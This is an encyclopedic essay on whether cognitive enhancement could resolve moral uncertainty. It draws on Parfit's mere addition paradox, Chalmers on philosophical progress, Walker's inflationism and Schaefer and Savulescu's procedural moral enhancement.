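# Can cognitive enhancement improve moral knowledge and resolve ethical uncertainty?

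## What it would mean for a better mind to resolve a moral question

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises mental abilities such as memory, reasoning or speed of thought above their present level. Schooling and caffeine are mild cases, and drugs, genetic selection and brain implants might one day do more. Enhancement matters to moral philosophy because some philosophers suspect that human minds are too limited to settle questions people have argued about for centuries, such as what they owe to strangers, to animals and to those not yet born. Others reply that intelligence does not determine what a person values, that excellent reasoners might still disagree, or that ordinary people could not tell whether an enhanced judge had become wiser or merely more persuasive.

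### Knowledge, uncertainty and disagreement

Moral knowledge is usually defined, roughly, as justified true belief about a moral matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses this definition to separate three grounds for denying that anyone has such knowledge: moral judgements might not be beliefs, might never be true, or might never be justified. Enhancement could plausibly supply better justification, but it could not turn moral judgements into beliefs if they are something else, or make any of them true if there are no moral truths.

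Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain even if a person knew all the non-moral facts. Much of the uncertainty in moral life is about the non-moral facts themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, has a patient with a skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it without curing it. Of two others, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If death is valued at −100, the cure at +100 and partial relief at +90, each risky drug has an expected value of 0 and the safe one has 90, so Jill should prescribe the safe one. Her uncertainty is entirely about the drugs, and a better pharmacologist would resolve it. But further facts about the case will not help someone who knows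 exactly what will happen whether or not they kill one person to save five, and who is evenly split between utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the most welfare, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent.

People disagree morally when they accept conflicting moral views. They can disagree without being uncertain, since each may feel sure. A dispute over the death penalty usually combines a factual disagreement about deterrence with a moral one about what murderers deserve. Ending a disagreement does not guarantee knowledge, because everyone may come to agree on a mistake.

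Disagreement also makes trouble for the word "better" in "a better mind". Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, calls moral enhancement direct when the enhancer tries to instil the beliefs, motives or actions that the enhancer takes to be correct. It is indirect when it makes people more likely to reach correct ones, without any commitment beforehand to what those are. A mind that counted as better because it shared its designer's opinions would have resolved nothing. So the claim worth testing concerns moral reliability, meaning how likely a person is to reach correct moral judgements, whatever makes them correct. Schaefer treats this as a matter of probability: some ways of thinking tend towards good moral results without guaranteeing them. (Schaefer and Julian Savulescu later picked out six capacities that they expected to have this tendency.)

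### More ability, or a different kind of mind

A mind can improve by getting more of an ability it already has. With a larger working memory, a person could keep every premise of a long argument in mind at once. With faster thought, a person could spend a single afternoon reading everything written on a question.

A change of cognitive architecture is a change in how a mind is built, such as new concepts, senses or emotional responses. It might have effects that faster thinking would not. It might give someone a sense that registers another animal's pain as directly as ears register sound, or make their sympathy grow in proportion to the number of people affected, so that a famine that killed a million felt a thousand times worse than one that killed a thousand.

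The line between improving existing mental abilities and adding new ones is blurry, since enough extra memory might let people form concepts that no one could form before. The distinction still matters because a faster version of a person starts out with more or less the same values. A new emotional response may change those values, and whether the change is an improvement is another moral question.

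Any mind, enhanced or not, needs a way to get from scattered opinions to a considered view, and the standard one in moral philosophy is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The term refers both to the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together and to the state this produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from considered judgements, those made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the person revises one or the other. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the principles do little more than organise the opinions the person began with. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about such things as psychology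 and free will, and any starting judgement may be revised. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, which ideally takes in every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on time, memory and reading, so more cognitive ability ought to bring people closer to the ideal. But even an elegant principle has no effect on the process until the person finds it convincing, so an enhanced mind would survey far more and still have to rely on its own judgements about what it surveyed.

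### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's puzzle about population size shows that a moral question can remain unresolved even when all the facts are known. *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996) gives a short version that compares three possible states of the world. The version below uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A life at welfare level 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, and a life at 40 is well worth living.

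| Outcome | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 100, plus 10 more at 40 | 1,400 | 70 |
| B | 20 people at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |

Many people make all of these judgements:

- A+ is no worse than A. The original ten lose nothing, and ten more people have lives they are glad to have.
- B is better than A+. It has more welfare in total, more on average, and an equal distribution.
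- B is worse than A. Everyone in B is worse off than anyone in A.

They cannot all be right if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. If B is worse than A but better than A+, then A is better than A+. This contradicts the claim that A+ is no worse than A.

Showing that B is better than A also requires assuming full comparability, which means that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If A+ is no worse than A, it is then at least as good as A, and since B is better than A+, B must also be better than A. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) states the argument with both assumptions. Someone who gives up comparability can avoid ranking B above A, but still cannot rank B below A.

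By the same reasoning, adding twenty people at 32 to B and then setting everyone's welfare at 64 produces a world of forty people that is better still. Twenty rounds from A lead to about ten and a half million people with welfare just above 1. Parfit used the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" for the general result that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any population of very happy people.

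Parfit thought the judgement that B is worse than A was the easiest of the three to deny, but he said he was "strongly drawn to this view" and hoped someone could defend it. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) rejects that judgement and accepts the Repugnant Conclusion as a theorem of ethics.

### Which parts a better mind would help with

A better mind could help with the logical part of this dispute, but people have already done most of that work. According to Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that any plausible ranking of populations must either imply the Repugnant Conclusion or break one of two conditions, which are roughly that adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse and that a gain in total, average and equality makes things better. No mind, however intelligent, can find a ranking that escapes a valid proof. Larry Temkin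 and Stuart Rachels have been willing to drop transitivity instead. Huemer objects that a person with intransitive preferences would pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with the option they started with and less money. Dropping transitivity may not help much anyway, since *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* derives the impossibility theorems without it.

People can still use logic to work out what each solution would require them to accept. Ranking by total welfare puts B first, A+ second and A last. Ranking by average welfare keeps the judgement that B is worse than A, but it also implies that adding a few people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding many who are mildly happy. A critical-level view holds that adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold, and makes the world worse if it is below. In this example,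 the threshold must exceed 60 to rank A above B, which implies that the birth of someone who would enjoy life at a welfare level of 55 makes the world worse. An enhanced reasoner could quickly work out such implications for questions where nobody has yet done so.

Greater ability would also clearly help with factual questions, though this example contains few of them because whoever sets it up stipulates the welfare levels. A government with a real population policy would need to know how more people would affect food, housing and the climate. Other relevant facts concern the people making the judgment. Huemer suggests several biases behind the feeling that a huge population of barely worthwhile lives is worse than a small happy one. People imagine living in each world and prefer the more pleasant one. They cannot picture a billion as much bigger than a million. They underrate small quantities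 that add up. For example, psychologists found that people were more willing to wear seatbelts after hearing the risk of injury over a lifetime than after hearing the risk per trip. People may also mistake a life slightly above zero welfare for one slightly below it.

A mind with proportionate sympathy and a good understanding of large numbers would be free of some of these biases, so there is reason to expect it to judge the Repugnant Conclusion differently. The biases explain much less about A and B, since anyone can picture twenty people and a life at 80 is a very good one. Of the biases Huemer suspects, only the habit of imagining oneself in each world seems to apply, and it distorts judgment only if the number of people who get to live matters. Huemer concedes that the two sides dispute exactly this.

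The conceptual part concerns what the question means. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that things are good only in some way, as a pen is good for writing or a holiday is good for the person who takes it. If they are right, asking which of two whole worlds is simply better misuses the word "better". Huemer answers that the question seems perfectly intelligible. That is a fair report of how it seems, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the intelligibility is an illusion.

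Conceptual work sometimes resolves a paradox. David Boonin-Vail built a parallel paradox about whether it is worse to *choose* B than to choose A, and Parfit agreed that it has a solution, because the merit of a choice can depend on what else is available. If you could save a stranger's arm at great sacrifice to yourself, doing so would be admirable, but doing nothing would be permissible. If you could also save both arms with the same sacrifice, saving only one would be wrong. This point resolves the paradox about choices but not the one about outcomes. A sharper mind might find a distinction that resolves the paradox about outcomes too, or it might replace "better" with a tidier notion and answer a different question.

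The remaining question is whether ten more lives at 80 make up for a loss of 20 to each of the original ten. This is an evaluative question, but reasoning can still help somewhat in answering it. Jan Narveson proposed that making people happy matters morally and making happy people does not, which would explain why B's larger total does not count in its favour. Parfit replied with the example of policies that use up resources. Such a policy can change who is later born, so the people who inherit a depleted world would not have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, yet there still seems to be something wrong with it. An enhanced mind could find many more such cases, but someone would still have to judge whether each case's implication is acceptable, and Parfit and Huemer judged differently from much the same arguments.

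### What would count as settling the rest

The answer depends on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether any of them are true.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Sayre-McCord (2005), in *Moral realism*, defines it more broadly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and at least some succeed, and treats independence as a further claim that only some versions make. For a realist, resolving the question about A and B means finding out how the two worlds compare. A better mind might be better at finding this out, but realism does not guarantee it. All of us could be wrong about facts that do not depend on our minds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on anti-realism, and so could a cleverer species.

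Other philosophers ground morality in idealised judgement, meaning what a person would think or want with full information and faultless reasoning. On this view, B is worse than A if that person would judge it so. Moral truth then depends on minds, but people can know mind-dependent facts, such as the price of a diamond. Enhancement looks most promising on this view, because an enhanced thinker comes closer to the idealised person whose judgement makes the answer correct. However, idealised people might not all give the same answer.

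Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes. A. J. Ayer held that calling stealing wrong is like saying "Stealing!" in a tone of disapproval. Resolving a moral question could then mean that a person makes their attitudes stable and consistent, or that two people come to share an attitude. Better reasoning would help with consistency, but it would not uncover a fact that made one consistent set of attitudes the right one. However, later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn have tried to show that their view still allows talk of moral truth.

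On a relativist view, a moral claim is true or false only relative to a person or group, so "B is worse than A" might be true for Parfit and false for Huemer. An enhanced mind could work out what each person's standards imply and show that some apparent conflicts are not real. But it could not tell us which of them was right independently of those standards, because on this view there is no such fact.

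Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to state truths and that all of them fail, much as an atheist thinks claims about God's wishes do. If they are right, the most a superior mind could do with Parfit's puzzle is see that neither ranking of A and B is true. Governments would still have to choose their population policies on some other basis.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, sorts the possibilities by what intelligent beings would discover or come to share. At one end, there are facts about what preferences one should have, and most advanced civilisations discover them. Near the middle, no values are correct for everyone, but there are right and wrong ways to reflect on what one wants, so a person could reach reflective equilibrium and still have reflected wrongly. At the far end, there are no normative facts at all, not even about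 what is rational. This goes further than moral error theory because it also removes any standard by which one mind could reason better than another.

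## The case that human intelligence is what limits moral knowledge

Philosophers have argued about the basic principles of morality for more than two thousand years and still disagree. The boldest case for enhancement starts from this record. Its defenders suspect that these moral questions have answers human brains are too weak to find, and conclude that people should at least consider making better brains.

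### Philosophy's record

Chalmers (2014) claims in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have converged on true answers to the big questions of their field much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He defines a field's "big questions" as those its members would list as such, and he includes the fundamental principles of morality among philosophy's.

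His main data come from a 2009 survey of about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, 47% of whom replied. Of those who replied, 26% accepted or leaned towards deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Another 24% favoured consequentialism, on which only results count, 18% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 32% gave some other answer. They agreed more about a particular case, in which 68% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one and 8% would not.

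One survey cannot show whether agreement has grown, so Chalmers also compared two old lists of problems. By the time he wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and had partly solved seven more. Philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) reports the same lack of convergence despite long-term growth in professional philosophers' output. Chalmers allows for exceptions, and one of his candidates is the moral claim that all people are equal, which philosophers now largely accept, as does much of society.

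He attributes the difference between the fields to their premises. A mathematician can argue from axioms that colleagues will not give up, and a physicist can argue from well-replicated observations. A philosopher arguing for a substantial conclusion nearly always needs a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. With Parfit's paradox, for example, people who learn that three judgements conflict give up different ones. Arguments do eliminate crude versions of a theory, but its supporters then develop a subtler version. Utilitarians, for instance, can say that people should usually follow ordinary moral rules because doing so has the best results.

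Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, suggests that the stalemate may exist because "we are not smart enough". He compares this limitation to people's inability to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall. Both are logically possible, but people lack the brainpower to do them.

Chalmers reports an argument by Peter van Inwagen for the same conclusion. Suppose that some level of intelligence is enough to answer the big questions. Humans are probably not far above it, given how little they have achieved, and it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it. So they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans already seem to be only just clever enough to answer a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions. That level may be a special threshold past which a species can eventually answer almost anything, and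 philosophical questions may or may not be within reach of such a species. He thinks nobody yet has strong reasons either way. If humans fall short, he says, they might still get answers by enhancing themselves or building more intelligent machines.

Another possible explanation for disagreement in ethics is that there are no moral truths for philosophers to converge on, a view with which Chalmers has some sympathy. He also observes that the ablest philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as the others do. If ability were the limit, one might expect them to agree at least a little more. Bostrom could answer that all philosophers fall within a narrow range of ability, and that the cleverest chimpanzee is no nearer to calculus than the dullest. That seems fair, but it also means that differences between existing philosophers are no evidence that limited intelligence explains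 their disagreement.

Someone may also have found the right moral theory already, in which case people lack the ability to recognise it as right. In *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, Dellsen, Lawler and Norton warn against confusing whether philosophers have made progress with whether they can tell that they have.

### Walker's proposal

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2002) takes the traditional aim of philosophy to be absolute knowledge, a final theory of everything, and doubts that humans, as evolved apes, can achieve it. He reads Hegel and Donald Davidson as denying any gap between this aim and human ability. Pragmatists such as Richard Rorty want philosophers to aim for something more modest, while Thomas Nagel keeps the traditional aim and expects to fall short of it. Walker proposes keeping the aim and trying to create philosophers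 capable of achieving it, an approach he calls "inflationism."

Walker thinks some of his opponents already accept part of his argument. Nagel wrote that his problems seemed to require "an order of intelligence wholly different from mine", and Walker thinks the obvious next step is to create such an intelligence. Hilary Putnam called for a moratorium on grand metaphysics because the project had failed, but he added that nobody could guess what another millennium might bring. Walker replies that nobody can guess what a change in human biology might bring either.

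Walker considers three ways to make such a change: genetic engineering, selective breeding and computers. His main example is a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,300 for humans and about 400 for an ape of human size. He offers two hypotheses for testing, that this creature would exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees, and that it could think about aspects of the universe correspondingly far beyond us. It might then design a successor with a still larger brain. Walker admits that the link between brain size and intelligence is loose, since dolphins have a higher ratio of brain to body than people do, and that no scale measures how much cleverer one species is than another. If higher intelligence proves impossible to create, he says, inflationism is finished.

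He leaves open whether anyone should run the experiment. The new beings might turn on their makers, but enforcing a worldwide ban might require a frighteningly repressive government. This is awkward for anyone who hopes enhancement will settle ethics, because unenhanced people would first have to answer a large moral question without its help.

### Truths beyond human thought

Walker borrows two analogies from Heraclitus, who said that the wisest man is like an ape beside a god, and that a man is to a god as a boy is to a man. We can name things a chimpanzee misses, such as Gödel's incompleteness proof, because we understand them ourselves. The analogies suggest that humans have limits too, but they don't show what those limits are, because we can't name what we ourselves miss.

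Walker makes the idea more precise by separating two kinds of scepticism. Justificatory scepticism is doubt about whether we can justify what we believe. Suppose there are two theories of the universe, the big bang and the steady state. The justificatory sceptic says that the evidence for the big bang might be misleading, perhaps because a demon planted it. Noetic scepticism is doubt about whether we can even think of the right theory, which might be a third one with so many separate starting conditions that no human could hold it in mind. In his later essay *The rise of God-like beings*, Walker adds that this kind of limit can exist even if no one else knows the truth, just as chimpanzees would be missing as much if humans had never existed.

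Both doubts apply to population ethics. A justificatory sceptic thinks the right theory may be the total view, the average view or a critical-level view, but that people cannot tell which. An enhanced mind might help by weighing the considerations more accurately. A noetic sceptic thinks the right theory may be none of these, because it uses a concept that nobody has and perhaps nobody could have. In that case, ranking the existing theories more carefully would be wasted effort.

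Davidson's work contains a well-known argument against noetic scepticism. He held that two groups have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other. He then argued that all languages can be translated into each other, so the idea of a conceptual scheme that humans could not share makes no sense. Walker points out that translation can work in only one direction, a possibility Davidson mentioned in a parenthesis and set aside. For example, a five-year-old cannot express everything an adult says, though the adult can express everything the child says. Similarly, a superior mind might be able to translate all of our thoughts into its language, while we could translate only some of its thoughts into ours.

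Walker also argues that even if Davidson is right about languages, there might be a form of communication as far above language as language is above the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. These calls carry information, but by Davidson's standard they are not a language, since no monkey could use them to express quantum physics. Davidson's argument would not rule out a form of communication above language, because it is only about languages.

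Morton (2014), in *Lockhart's problem*, adds that people often know that someone is thinking without knowing what that person thinks, as he does with some mathematicians. A five-year-old can know that Morton understands things she doesn't, just as Morton can know that a genius understands things he doesn't.

Walker claims only to have shown that Davidson's argument is incomplete where it matters most, not to have refuted it. That seems right. His case makes it reasonable to believe that there could be truths humans cannot think, but it leaves open whether any of them are moral.

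### Minds built differently

Grasping a missing concept might require a different kind of mind, not just a bigger brain of the same design. Bostrom notes that some animals have sonar or sense magnetic fields, and that people have special sensibilities such as a sense of humour and an appreciation of music. There is no reason to think these are the only sensibilities a mind could have. He draws on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it under ideal conditions, and suggests that some of our values may lie in ways of living we cannot yet appreciate.

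In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) asks what it would take for an artificial mind to be more sophisticated than ours, excluding anything achievable just by making a human-level mind faster, larger or more numerous. He thinks the main flaw in human cognitive architecture is a built-in belief that the self and the world are deeply divided.

According to Shanahan, this belief develops in stages. Any creature that investigates the world has to distinguish how things seem from how they are. It can then wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion, and it may conclude that it can be certain only of itself and its own thoughts. It now seems to be a self cut off from the world, facing questions that neither data nor new definitions will settle, such as what consciousness really is. McGinn thinks people cannot solve these problems because they lack the right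 concepts. Shanahan thinks people have a bad habit of assuming there must be a deep fact of the matter, and that a mind without this habit would stop asking.

Shanahan illustrates this with creatures, adapted from the philosopher John Campbell, that regularly split in two and merge with one another. Each half inherits the memories of the whole, and there are stable periods in between so that the creatures can complete a train of thought. They could do science and even entertain Descartes' doubt, but they would naturally conclude "there is thought", with no "I" doing the thinking. A person who can have their mind copied onto a computer badly wants to know whether they would survive, but Shanahan says that questions of personal survival lose their significance for minds like these creatures'.

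Shanahan does not apply this to ethics, but many moral views depend on the boundaries between persons. Narveson's, for example, treats improving an existing life as quite different from starting a new one. A creature that had never had a life of its own in our sense might find that distinction baffling.

It is harder to say whether the creature would be right. Russell complained that the later Wittgenstein, on whom Shanahan draws, had grown tired of serious thinking and invented a doctrine to make it unnecessary. One could make the same complaint about a mind that gets rid of a question by ceasing to care about it. A being that merges with its neighbours every week may have no use for the difference between its own death and a stranger's, but people, who live one life each, may still have good reason to care about that difference. This kind of change also has little to do with intelligence.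 Shanahan thinks an artificial mind of merely human ability might manage it, because it lacks a biological heritage.

### What facts could settle

Better minds might settle most moral disputes by discovering more facts. In *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), from his newsletter Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens expects factual discoveries to eventually eliminate almost all moral disagreement. He accepts that facts alone cannot fully determine what people ought to do, but he thinks most disagreements that appear to come from conflicting basic values actually have other causes.

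Several of Dickens's examples concern minds. He suspects that there is a fact about how to weigh one person's experiences against another's, and that solving the problem of consciousness would reveal it. There may also be a fact about whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one. He argues that if personal identity has no metaphysical significance, then views that treat creating a person differently from changing an existing person's life must be false. Other examples are more mathematical. John Harsanyi showed in 1955, roughly, that if a utility function can represent each individual's welfare, and if an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall, then some version of utilitarianism is true. Dickens thinks the first condition is a factual claim but agrees that the second is a moral principle.

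Dickens expects reflection to settle some of the remaining disputes. Suppose Alice would rather give to one identifiable person than to a larger anonymous group. She can imagine the same money helping that person and several others, without anyone telling her who any of them are. Dickens says she would surely prefer this. A comment on the essay on the forum LessWrong adds historical examples. The theory of evolution probably helped animal welfare by showing that humans and animals do not differ in kind, and medicine discredited the belief that certain diseases were divine punishments.

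These examples make it plausible that many moral disputes depend on facts nobody yet knows, but it is harder to accept that almost all do. The argument about personal identity needs the further premise that a distinction with no deep metaphysical basis cannot matter morally, and someone could accept every fact about identity and still deny that premise. Dickens also believes people resist the mere addition paradox because they are insensitive to large numbers. Like Huemer's similar suggestion, this does little to explain why anyone would prefer A to B.

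Dickens himself lists four moral beliefs that he cannot imagine any investigation supporting or undermining:

- Pleasure is good and suffering is bad.
- Nothing except good and bad experiences can be good or bad in itself.
- Other people's experiences matter as well as one's own.
- All beings' experiences matter equally, whoever has them.

Almost everyone accepts the first and third beliefs, though Dickens says they could all be wrong. Many people reject the second and fourth, and he is unsure of them himself. He uses the fourth to derive both the total view of population ethics and the claim that experiences do not count for less because an animal has them. So by his own account, facts may be unable to settle two of the largest disputes in ethics.

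He also points out that people do change their minds about basic values. Peter Singer persuaded many readers, Dickens among them, to give equal consideration to everyone's interests. But nobody has a good theory of what makes an argument for a basic value good rather than merely convincing. A more intelligent mind might come up with such a theory, which could be more useful than further facts about brains.

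### From physics to ethics

Walker's examples of what apes and children cannot grasp come from physics, logic, philosophy and the arts, and his example of a theory too complex for humans comes from cosmology. None of them is a moral truth, but there are moral examples too. A chimpanzee cannot understand a promise to the dead or a duty to people who will be born in 300 years, so a mind far more intelligent than ours might recognise kinds of obligation we have never thought of.

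But having the concepts has not led humans to agree. Scientists can use experiments to test a theory that relies on a new concept, but Chalmers finds that empirical and formal methods rarely produce consensus in ethics, because a further premise has to connect the result to a moral conclusion. He believes that an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental empirical truths could work out every other truth. But he acknowledges that the basic normative principles might have to be added to those starting truths, in which case even ideal reasoners might not be able to know them.

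The mere addition paradox also doesn't look too complicated for a human brain, since it involves only twenty people and simple arithmetic. A noetic sceptic has to say that people lack some concept that would make the answer obvious, and there is no independent sign of such a concept. Even McGinn, famous for arguing that human minds cannot solve certain problems, treats ethics as a mixed case. His *Can We Solve the Problems of Philosophy?* lists moral values as a stubborn problem alongside consciousness and free will, but his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy* puts normative questions of ethics and politics in a separate category.

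### Answers that people cannot follow

If the truth about population ethics can be expressed only in something beyond language, a superior mind could know it and we would be as uncertain as before. Translating our question into the superior mind's terms would still help a little, because it could understand the question perfectly and would at least be answering the right one.

People can also use some answers that they do not fully grasp. According to *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* (2017), a reply to McGinn, we might be able to represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically. For example, nobody can picture Bostrom's 200-dimensional sphere, but a student can calculate its volume from a formula. An enhanced mind might similarly give people a formula for ranking populations that they could state and apply without understanding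 why it was right.

Whether this would resolve someone's uncertainty depends on what they wanted to know. A government choosing between two population policies might need only the ranking. Chalmers suggests that if a community defers to the few individuals who know something, the community may count as knowing it too. But the formula wouldn't help someone who wanted to understand why B is better or worse than A, and they would also have to decide whether to believe it.

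### More ability and more questions

Morton asks whether people with greater powers of thought would be less puzzled by the world. They could answer more questions, but they could also ask more. He says that one creature has more answering power than another if it can solve many problems that the other cannot, and more asking power if it can distinguish possibilities that the other cannot. A week-old orphaned puppy fed from a bottle is not puzzled, because it cannot tell a bottle from a teat. At six months it can distinguish between a ball being there and being gone, so it searches the grass for a lost ball and looks again the next day.

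Morton conjectures that the ability to ask questions tends to grow with the ability to answer them, because solving problems often means drawing new distinctions. Physicists had to separate force, momentum and kinetic energy before they could distinguish heat from temperature. More capable creatures might therefore be as puzzled as we are, but about things that never occur to us. Morton acknowledges that this is a guess, and he has argued elsewhere that the balance between the two abilities depends on how complicated the world is, which nobody can determine by reasoning alone.

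The history of ethics seems to fit his guess. Nobody could be troubled by the mere addition paradox until someone had distinguished the total welfare of a population from its average. Dickens finds that 23 of the 41 philosophical thought experiments on a Wikipedia list date from 1960 or later. He takes this as a sign that philosophers' methods are improving, but many of these thought experiments are also new problems.

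This objection matters little to someone who wants one particular answer. If an enhanced mind could show that B is better than A, that result would still hold even if the mind discovered ten further puzzles. The objection is more serious for Walker's hope of completing philosophy, since total moral uncertainty might rise with every gain in ability. New distinctions can also reopen old questions. If a mind found five different things people might mean by "better", it could rank A and B in all five senses, but someone would still have to decide which ranking a government should act on.

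## The case for improving the parts of moral reasoning

Juries have to reach verdicts and governments have to pass laws long before anyone completes philosophy. Others mostly need them to get moral questions right more often, whether or not their answers amount to knowledge. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) propose improving particular parts of the way people reason to achieve this. Their project is much smaller than Walker's. It doesn't require larger-brained successors, and they don't promise that anyone will find the final moral theory.

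### Judges picked without looking at their verdicts

The obvious way to find reliable moral judges is to count how many questions they get right. But disputed questions have no agreed answer key. Whoever marks the answers must already have settled the questions, and someone can then ask why anyone should think the marker reliable. Schaefer and Savulescu find a way round this in a 1951 paper by John Rawls, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which describes a class of "competent moral judges" with four characteristics:

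- They have at least normal intelligence, which Rawls takes to be roughly what intelligence tests measure.
- They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and they know the particular facts of the case.
- They are reasonable. They follow the evidence, look for reasons on each side, stay willing to reconsider, and try to allow for their own prejudices.
- They understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagination, and give each one the care they would give it if it were their own.

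The list mentions no verdicts or moral principles. Rawls wanted to support moral principles partly by showing that competent judges already seem to follow them intuitively. If he had defined a competent judge as someone who tries to produce the most happiness, discovering that competent judges are utilitarians would not have supported utilitarianism. So he chose characteristics that people generally need to gain knowledge, and habits of imagination that they seem to need to make fair decisions. He contrasts this with ideologies, which reserve moral insight for one race or class on grounds that have no known connection with gaining knowledge.

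Rawls's account fits awkwardly with hopes for enhancement in two ways. He deliberately set a low intelligence requirement for his judges, because he assumed that people of normal intelligence have moral insight too, not only brilliant ones. He also relied on a judgement only if, among other conditions, the case was a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and competent judges largely agreed about it. If a third of them decided one way, a third decided the other way and the rest did not know, he would discard all their answers. Parfit's choice between populations A and B would fail both conditions. Rawls wanted secure judgements on which to base principles, whereas Schaefer and Savulescu suggest that enhancement could achieve the most on controversial questions.

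### Six capacities in place of intelligence

Schaefer and Savulescu keep Rawls's approach but drop intelligence from the list. Intelligence tests partly measure mathematical skill, which has no clear bearing on most moral reasoning. Some researchers have found that more intelligent people are more altruistic, but this correlation does not show that intelligence causes altruism, and altruism is only one part of morality. Schaefer and Savulescu want an explanation of how improving each target of enhancement would improve moral judgements. Their argument for each target is theoretical, and it takes experiments to find out whether, for example, more able people are less biased.

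**Logical competence** is the only ability measured by intelligence tests that they keep. Correct moral judgements, whatever they are, should be consistent with each other. Suppose someone believes that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, however mild the corruption, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that this politician should go unpunished because of all the good she does. These beliefs can't all be true, and a better logician is more likely to notice that.

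**Conceptual understanding** is a clear grasp of what a moral idea means, what it applies to and how much weight it has against other ideas. Someone who thinks killing is wrong needs a view of what counts as killing before they can apply this belief to a doctor who turns off a ventilator. Testing whether people have the right concept of justice would amount to testing their politics, so Schaefer and Savulescu focus on general abilities such as reflection and attention to detail.

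**Empirical competence** helps because most moral conclusions rest partly on factual premises. The principle "anyone who accepts bribes should be punished" supports punishing Senator Barney only if he accepted a bribe. A juror with a good memory and a sound sense of which witnesses to believe will more often be right about whether he did, and therefore about whether he should be punished.

**Openness to revision** is a willingness to change one's mind for good reasons. Someone can notice a contradiction in their views but leave it unresolved out of pride or attachment, in which case their logical competence has not improved those views.

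**Empathetic understanding** is the ability to appreciate what an experience is like for someone else. People weighing torture against preventing terrorism will judge more accurately if they have some idea of how bad torture is. Schaefer and Savulescu chose empathy over sympathy because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, which is already a moral commitment. They also reject Rawls's test of treating other people's interests as one's own. A man who thinks homosexuality is wrong might say that if he were gay he would deserve discrimination, and so miss how much it hurts the people who face it.

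**Avoidance of bias** means keeping irrelevant factors out of a judgement. Staying neutral is hardest here because deciding what is relevant is itself a moral question, such as whether favouring one's compatriots is fair or biased. Schaefer and Savulescu think a few modest assumptions about relevance do no harm. For anyone who disagrees, they offer a narrower definition, under which people are biased only when they are swayed by something they themselves consider irrelevant. A racist who fully believes that race is relevant would then count as unbiased, but they think such people are now rare and that most racism today violates the racist's own standards.

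The capacities also reinforce each other. Better factual knowledge supplies the premises of a logical argument, and openness allows people to change their minds in response to its conclusion. Schaefer and Savulescu want schools to teach more logic and perhaps some empathy, and the people who choose jurors and ethics committees to consider such capacities. They admit that their programme amounts to making people better philosophers. They claim only that philosophical thinking is more reliable than not reflecting at all, even though philosophers agree on little.

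### Why not simply instil the right values?

Improving any of the six capacities would be indirect enhancement, as opposed to direct enhancement, which instils the values themselves. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) argues against large-scale direct enhancement, using three arguments adapted from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

First, the enhancer may be wrong. Every policy carries this risk, but people can usually discover a mistake and correct it. A programme that instilled one moral outlook in everyone would leave no dissenters to point out the mistake. Mill's example was Marcus Aurelius, a wise emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a shared doctrine.

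Schaefer argues that direct moral enhancement would be contentious even if it instilled only traits everyone admires, such as altruism and a sense of justice, because people disagree about what justice is and how much altruism morality demands. Using a drug or a gene to strengthen one motive would favor a particular view of how to balance it against the others. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu had earlier argued that humanity needs such interventions to avoid catastrophes like nuclear war. Schaefer thinks Mill's example also counters their argument, because the emperor too believed that survival was at stake, and a society that can no longer correct its morals may suffer a different catastrophe.

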